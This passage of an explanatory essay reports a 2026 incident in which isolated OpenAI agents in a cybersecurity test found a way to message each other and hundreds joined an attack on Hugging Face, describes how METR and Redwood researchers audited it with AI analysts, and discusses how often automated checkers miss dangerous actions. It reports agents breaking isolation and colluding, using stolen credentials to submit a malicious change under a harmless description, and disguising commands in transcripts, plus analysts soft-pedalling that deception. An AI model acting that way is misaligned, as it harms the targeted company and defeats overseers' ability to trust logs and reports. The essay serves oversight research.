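After an incident, an auditor may have to work out what many agents did over several days. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

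The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Semafor compared the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. The researchers therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, look for patterns and pick out passages for people to check. Many of these copies directed further agents. According to Hall and Thompson, OpenAI had to raise the researchers' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

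The analysts made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Checking samples by hand was hard because a short passage made little sense without its context and the analysts had written well over a thousand pages.

METR also found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. Claude Code reduces this influence by hiding the worker's explanations,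 but METR's researchers needed the agents' reasoning to learn why the agents had joined the attack.

Another concern was that the analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack. Most of the other agents were instances of an unreleased research model. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysts' reports but were not confident they would have caught one. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. All the examples the researchers found were small trials and easy to spot, but an auditor that reads only a transcript could miss a better disguise.

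METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. The analysts were most trustworthy when they led a person to a passage they could read in context. When the researchers had to rely on an analyst's summary, they had much less protection against its mistakes.

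### Faults that nobody finds

Deployment produces plenty of data about flags but very little about the outputs that an auditor passes, because a missed fault is noticed only if it later causes visible trouble or someone happens to examine it. Checking a random sample of approved actions would give an unbiased estimate of the misses, but it takes a lot of work when dangerous actions are rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the actions that reach auto mode's checker is dangerous and the checker misses 17% of those, a person would have to read nearly 6,000 approvals, on average, to find one miss. This helps explain why Anthropic's set of real cases contains only 52 actions.

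Companies can create more cases artificially, as OpenAI did for Auto-review and Anthropic did for its testers, but the measured recall then depends on which dangers the company thought of. A company that tests its own product also chooses which cases to include and which results to publish, and even an honest company has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic did publish an unflattering miss rate on real actions, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

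Independent researchers can choose different cases, but they rarely have access to a company's real traffic and have their own grading problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. It included only 35 correct changes, so its false-alarm rates are imprecise. Claude 5.5 models also judged whether each review had named the real fault, and such graders may favour reviews that resemble their own writing. A review graded as naming the wrong fault could still have described a real one.
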